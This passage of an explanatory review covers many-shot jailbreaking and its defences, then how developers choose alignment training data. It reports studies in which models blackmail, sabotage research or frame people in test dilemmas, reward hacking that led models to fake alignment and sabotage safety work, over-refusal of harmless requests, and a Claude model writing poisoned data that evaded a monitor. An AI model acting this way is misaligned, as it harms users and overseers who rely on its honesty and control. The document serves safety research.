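Models also learned the format of the demonstrations separately from whether to comply. When the demonstrated answers began with "Answer:", Llama began 86.9% of its refusals the same way. Gemma almost never did, so refusing seems to override the other patterns in its prompt.

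### How the training stage changes the inference

Dai and Patel repeated the second test on versions of OLMo that its developers had released from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, which means 31 harmless demonstrations would multiply the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.37. After preference optimisation, β₂ was −0.011, not significantly different from zero, and it remained so after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

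Any helpful answer apparently made the version with only supervised fine-tuning more cooperative in general. Preference optimisation may have corrected this because it compares a better answer with a worse one for the same request, which teaches the model where helpfulness should stop. But this evidence comes from one family of models, and the training data may also have differed between stages. Even after preference optimisation, the final OLMo model complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose.

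### Delaying the effect or preventing it

A defender needs to know whether safety training only raises the number of harmful demonstrations needed, or stops their evidence from accumulating. In the power law, the first would raise C and the second would reduce r to zero. Suppose that K is zero, r is 0.5, and the model complies once the surprise falls to an eighth of C. This takes 64 demonstrations. If training doubles C, it takes 256, and if training halves r, it takes 4,096. If r is zero, no number is enough. (In the crossover formula of Bigelow and colleagues, delay corresponds to a lower prior b and prevention to a γ of zero.)

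Anil and colleagues found that training only delayed the jailbreak. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C but did not lower r. Training models to respond safely to prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations had the same result. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

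Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a formula based on Bayes' rule. With two competing explanations, it gives

odds of the unsafe explanation = prior odds × (P₁ / P₂)^(En)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the unsafe and safe explanations give to each demonstration, and E measures how efficiently the model uses it. Suppose P₁ is 80%, P₂ is 20% and E is 0.1. If the unsafe explanation has a prior probability of 1%, it becomes the more likely one after about 33 demonstrations. Cutting the prior to 0.01% only raises the number to about 66. On this account, even a hundredfold reduction in the prior gives the defender little extra protection.

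Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, and found that tuning had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviour but hadn't stopped the model from learning it from demonstrations. However, the formula fitted real models about as well as the power law did, and the two can give very different estimates of how long a delay will be. In toy models, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Preference optimisation changed more than the prior, but it also made the wanted behaviour less probable.

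The evidence that the attack can be prevented comes from more specific training. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that fine-tuning its models on examples in which safe behaviour follows unsafe demonstrations effectively neutralised the attack, even with 256 demonstrations. But outside researchers have repeatedly found the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in that family. Meta's result may depend on the size of the model or on the benchmark it used.

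Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, further trained the same small Llama model on about 4,000 examples. Some showed the model recovering from a long series of bad demonstrations, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles that required in-context learning. Before this training, the model gave inappropriate answers to 21% to 46% of harmful requests at the longest prompt lengths tested, depending on the data set and the judge. Afterwards, it did so for 1% to 4%. The surprise also fell much more slowly as demonstrations accumulated, and on some data sets it no longer fell at all.

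The model did as well as before on a task it could learn only from demonstrations, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging because Anil and colleagues had feared that any fix would damage in-context learning. However, judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to the variety of conversation formats in the training data. It may also have helped that they trained and tested on similar numbers of demonstrations, with at most 48 in the tests, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. On one data set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful answers would start to reappear at around 256 demonstrations, so in some cases even their method may only delay harmful answers, though for a long time.

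GPT-OSS-20B is the best example in Dai and Patel's tests of a model whose refusals don't seem to wear down. Its compliance rate stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations, and they suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist such prompts. The result doesn't show what would happen with thousands of demonstrations.

### Demonstrations of refusal

If harmful demonstrations weaken refusals, a developer might try to strengthen them by adding demonstrations of refusal. In early tests by Anil and colleagues, adding refusals to the beginning of a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding written warnings before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%.

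Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, had much more success with a single refusal placed after the user's request. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful demonstrations | 58.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% |

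The success rate stayed at or below 4.2% with up to 256 harmful demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already fairly resistant, and the added refusal lowered its rate from 10.5% to 4.2%. The side effects were small. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 9.0% without the defence, and its maths score fell by 0.3 points. A competing defence that retrained the model raised wrongful refusals to 28%. Some of the exact figures are uncertain, because the paper reports Llama's 63.5% for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 64 in another.

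Chen and colleagues explain the defence by treating in-context learning as a temporary form of fine-tuning. As harmful demonstrations accumulated, the model's internal state for the same request moved from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. They argue that each demonstration acts like a small training step, and a refusal like a large step in the opposite direction. But their formula adds the two effects, so it doesn't explain why the refusal's position matters so much. Recency bias probably explains at least part of the difference. All four attacks they tested existed before the defence, so the results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

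Demonstrations of refusal can also backfire. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined three refusals with two kinds of system prompt. A role prompt told the model that it was a safe assistant, and a task prompt told it that its task was to give safe answers. They then used six types of attack that don't rely on many demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of safe replies:

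| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that refusals help with role prompts and do harm with task prompts, but the harm is clearer than the benefit. Their average gain of 2.2 points for role prompts leaves out the reasoning model, while their average loss of 8.7 points for task prompts includes it. With all five rows included, refusals lowered safety by 0.9 points on average even with role prompts. The average over all four data sets was also slightly negative.

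### Reasoning and screening

The poor results for Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode contrast with what OpenAI has reported. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason before answering. A variety of attacks then succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models more vulnerable when attackers had access to the reasoning steps. So whether reasoning protects a model depends on the model and on what the attacker can see.

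A developer can also screen a prompt before the model answers it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two common methods. One measures how improbable the text is, and the other uses a separate model, such as WildGuard, to recognise harmful content. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the first method lowered the success rate of harmful demonstrations against Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5%. Such demonstrations can be fluent, so a check for improbable text can miss them.

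Anthropic reported more success with classifying and modifying prompts, which in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues give the same figures for adding warnings, so they don't show how well a classifier would work alone. A developer can also screen the model's reply together with the request. Harmful demonstrations can still influence the model, but screening can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

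## How should developers choose alignment data?

Screening can stop a harmful reply from reaching a user, but it doesn't change the model. To do that, a developer has to decide how many training examples to use, which to include or leave out, and what their answers should contain. A few thousand examples can be enough to teach a well-defined behaviour. The content of the answers seems to matter more than their number, and removing bad examples often helps less than developers might expect.

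### How few examples are enough?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites, including popular answers on Stack Exchange and how-to articles from wikiHow. They wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers shared one helpful style. They chose this design because they thought that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge to users.

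Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and usually preferred them to those of a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In further tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than uniform "how to" questions from wikiHow, although the two sites differ in other ways.

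The results for safety were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model declining all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. With only ten prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The model was more likely to fail when the user only implied malicious intent. For example, it gave dosing advice to someone who planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

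Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in long conversations from 45% to 76%. A few dozen examples can teach a format that the model has already seen many times in its original training, but thirteen refusals cover very few of the ways a request can be harmful.

More recent work has used small data sets to improve safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that propose a training method, test it on safety benchmarks and improve it over many rounds. One such agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model's alignment scores, using 100 to 1,000 times less data than the alignment stages of published open models.

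But these scores covered only the ten failures the study targeted, such as deception and flattery. The number of examples also doesn't reflect the work of finding them, since the agents could try many methods and keep the best. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that the training may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

### Choosing from a large pool

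A developer who already has a large data set can try to find the most useful part of it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, did this with two sets of 52,000 instructions and answers. To save computation, they scored the examples with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained five sets of LoRA matrices on it and recorded the size of each example's gradient after the first and second passes through the data. The score is approximately

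score = (G₁ − G₂) / G₁ × 1 / V

G₁ and G₂ are the average gradient sizes after the first and second passes, and V is the variance between the five versions after the second. If an example's gradient shrinks from 10 to 4 and V is 0.5, the score is 1.2. If the five versions differ more and V is 2, the score is only 0.3. The method therefore gives higher scores to examples that the model learns quickly and consistently.

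Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models on the top 5%, 10% or 15% of each data set, which is 2,600 to 7,800 examples. Human raters compared a model trained on the top 10% with one trained on everything. On 100 prompts, the top-10% model won 44 and lost 37 with one data set, and won 49 and lost 43 with the other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the top 10% was about as good as the full set, but not clearly better.

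When Yuan and colleagues trained all the weights and used language models as judges, models trained on a random 10% of the data did nearly as well as models trained on all of it, losing more often than they won by 2 to 7% of comparisons. Models trained on the selected 10% won more often than they lost, by 6 to 16%. The training set can therefore be cut mainly because the data is redundant, and careful selection adds a smaller benefit.

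The method may be a poor way to choose safety data. The judges rated helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, but not safety. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the score ignores the direction of the gradient, so it may undervalue examples that are crucial for rare behaviours. Refusals are rare in most general-purpose data, so a developer who discards 90% of the examples would be wise to keep the refusals.

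### Right actions and the reasons for them

The strongest evidence on what the answers should contain comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model acts as an agent with a goal it can pursue by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did one of these things 22% of the time on average.

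The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only the responses in which the assistant didn't take the bait. Training on these lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added system prompt, which told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and respect rules. They deleted this prompt before training. The new responses took the same kinds of action but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and they worked much better:

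| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Right actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the last set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These examples look much less like the test, where the assistant acts as an agent, but they worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour.

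The evidence calculation for the film reviews suggests why the reasoning matters. An assistant that passes up a chance to commit blackmail might have principles, but it might also have overlooked the chance or found an easier way to reach its goal. The action alone is consistent with all three explanations, but the first becomes more likely if the assistant also states its reason.

Still, the experiments don't prove that the reasons caused the improvement. The amount of data doesn't explain it, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set. But the added system prompt could have improved the responses in other ways. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this final rewrite,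 the misalignment rate was 19%, so the rewriting clearly mattered, but it could have changed the tone, accuracy and judgement of the answers as well as their reasoning.

Developers can also vary the form of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. In another experiment, they added more complex system prompts and descriptions of software tools to the situations used in reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster. Until then, nearly all of this safety training had been plain conversations, which may be why it carried over poorly to agents.

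### The cost of refusing too much

Training a model to refuse is easy to overdo. When Luo and colleagues trained their model on rewritten refusals, its safety score barely rose, but its score on a test of wrongful refusals fell by half.

Even a small increase in wrongful refusals affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. New training reduces the share of harmful requests the model answers from 15% to 5%, but raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 1% to 2%. The model then gives 100 fewer harmful answers a day and refuses 9,990 more harmless requests. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about biological weapons, but not if they are about insults.

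A likely cause is training data in which every request about a given subject is harmful. If the model refuses every training question about poison, it could be learning to refuse help with poisoning people or to refuse anything that mentions poison. A helpful answer about which garden plants are toxic to dogs fits only the first explanation. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones should therefore be especially useful. Ackerman and Panickssery's model refused fewer harmless requests after they included ordinary conversations in its training data, which is consistent with this, but they didn't test closely matched pairs.

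### Stopping bad lessons from spreading

Sometimes a developer can't avoid training on bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model may find a way to pass a programming task's tests without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* found that models that learned to do this also became worse in other ways. They pretended to share their developers' aims in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of attempts on another.

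Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, largely prevented this. The models still cheated as often, but IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that blatant misalignment almost disappeared. Anthropic now uses the technique to train Claude.

The explanation is the same as for insecure code that a user requested. If an assistant is told that only passing the tests matters, a malicious one might cheat 95% of the time and a well-meaning one 90%, so one case of cheating adds only 0.05 to the evidence for malice.

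Good behaviour should also count for more when the instructions discourage it. Say a principled assistant behaves well 95% of the time and an unprincipled one 80% of the time. One good response then favours the principled assistant by a log-likelihood ratio of 0.17. Under an instruction to stop at nothing, the figures might be 80% and 20%, and the ratio rises to 1.39, about eight times as much. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that well-behaved responses in the training data lowered misalignment more when a ruthless instruction was placed before them.

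Inoculation can also teach the model to misbehave whenever it sees the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found this with the Hitler persona, and *Homeopathic Learning* shows that adding good examples can make it worse. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt. When they tested the model with that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. They then replaced 80% of the examples with good answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% with the inoculation prompt, but was 4.5% with the ordinary one. These figures come from the point in each training run where misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest, so they may overstate the typical effect.

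As in the paper's other tests, the good examples lead the model to link the bad behaviour to the prompt instead of the task. This kind of contrast helps teach a model which questions about poison to refuse, but here it teaches the model when to misbehave. The effect was weaker when the good examples were less similar to the bad ones. The rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matching tasks and 6.0% when maths problems did.

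One possible remedy is to put the inoculation prompt on some of the good examples too, so that it no longer predicts cheating. But this might also weaken the inoculation, and *Homeopathic Learning* didn't test the remedy.

Developers can also mix in good examples without using an inoculation prompt, or add them afterwards. About 200 harmless examples can be enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on standard questions. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that the bad behaviour can remain in contexts that resemble the original training data. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the misalignment that reward hacking causes, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' results with stories about well-behaved AIs, because they say they would not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking when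 the training rewards it.

### What screening can remove

Developers can also prevent bad lessons by removing the examples that teach them. For Google's Gemini models, the fine-tuning data is the natural place to look for these examples. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal report from Google DeepMind, found that most of the safety-related traits its researchers examined came from the original training combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that other model families may differ.

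Even so, removing the bad examples often fails. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. The answers in supervised fine-tuning data often come from a teacher model. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts for which replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

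This resembles Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting answers changes a model more than deleting them. The reason may be the same if the teacher's other answers contain faint signs of the trait. Engels and Nanda list seven possible explanations, including mild versions of a trait that filters miss and hidden transfer like that seen with lists of numbers. They don't yet know which features of the data carry the traits.

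*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) presents a gradient-based method that can identify a hidden trait in data without any labelled examples of it. The researchers already knew the trait in the data they used, and their test relied on matching sets of poisoned and clean data, which a developer would seldom have.

A filter also has to be fast enough to process a whole data set. One option is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal state instead of its written output. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used probes on small models to choose good training answers for Llama-2-7B. The resulting models did about as well as those trained on answers chosen by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and both methods beat random selection. But those probes rated answer quality, and harmful content may be harder to recognise. Kowal and colleagues' similar method, based on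 an "evil" direction, sometimes missed harmful maths mistakes entirely.

Some evidence suggests that targeted repairs can work on real data. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models' training data, described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's preference data. Goodfire then tested fixes aimed at those examples, and the fixes kept the broader improvements from the training. Goodfire could do this because the training data and methods were public, but a developer could do the same privately with its own data.

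Filters also remove harmless examples. If 1,000 of 100,000 examples are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones will remove 950 harmful examples and 1,980 harmless ones. A filter for harmful content will probably flag careful answers about drugs, weapons or abuse more often than other harmless examples. These answers teach a model when not to refuse, so strict screening could make it refuse harmless requests.

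### Testing the model as well as the data

A determined adversary can write data that passes a filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could test its data against the monitor repeatedly, and it eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Developers can also use such data to improve their monitors. But a filter that rejected all fiction would remove useful data too, since stories about well-behaved AIs were among the examples that made Claude safer.

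An example's effect depends on the rest of the data, so judging each example separately is not enough, even if every judgement is perfect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, for instance, the reward-hacking examples seemed almost harmless until the researchers added good examples. These experiments show that a developer has to test the model trained on the final mixture. They used small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often examples interact this way by accident.

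The choice of test also matters, because error on held-out text can be misleading. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that this error rose during training while the quality of the model's answers improved, so they chose the final version by reading answers to 50 prompts.

A safety test also becomes less informative once a developer trains on examples like it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The blackmail test alone would not have shown this difference.

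Some tests should resemble the training data in ways that ordinary questions don't. After training on the mixture of reward hacking and good answers, Qwen3-8B seemed normal with an ordinary system prompt. With a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt used in training but didn't mention reward hacking, 9.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 5.0% before training. Developers who record the instructions, formats and sources in their training data can write test prompts based on each.

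Developers also need to repeat the tests after later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and high-quality answers lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Anthropic has not tested whether the gains from its automated researchers' small data sets last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.
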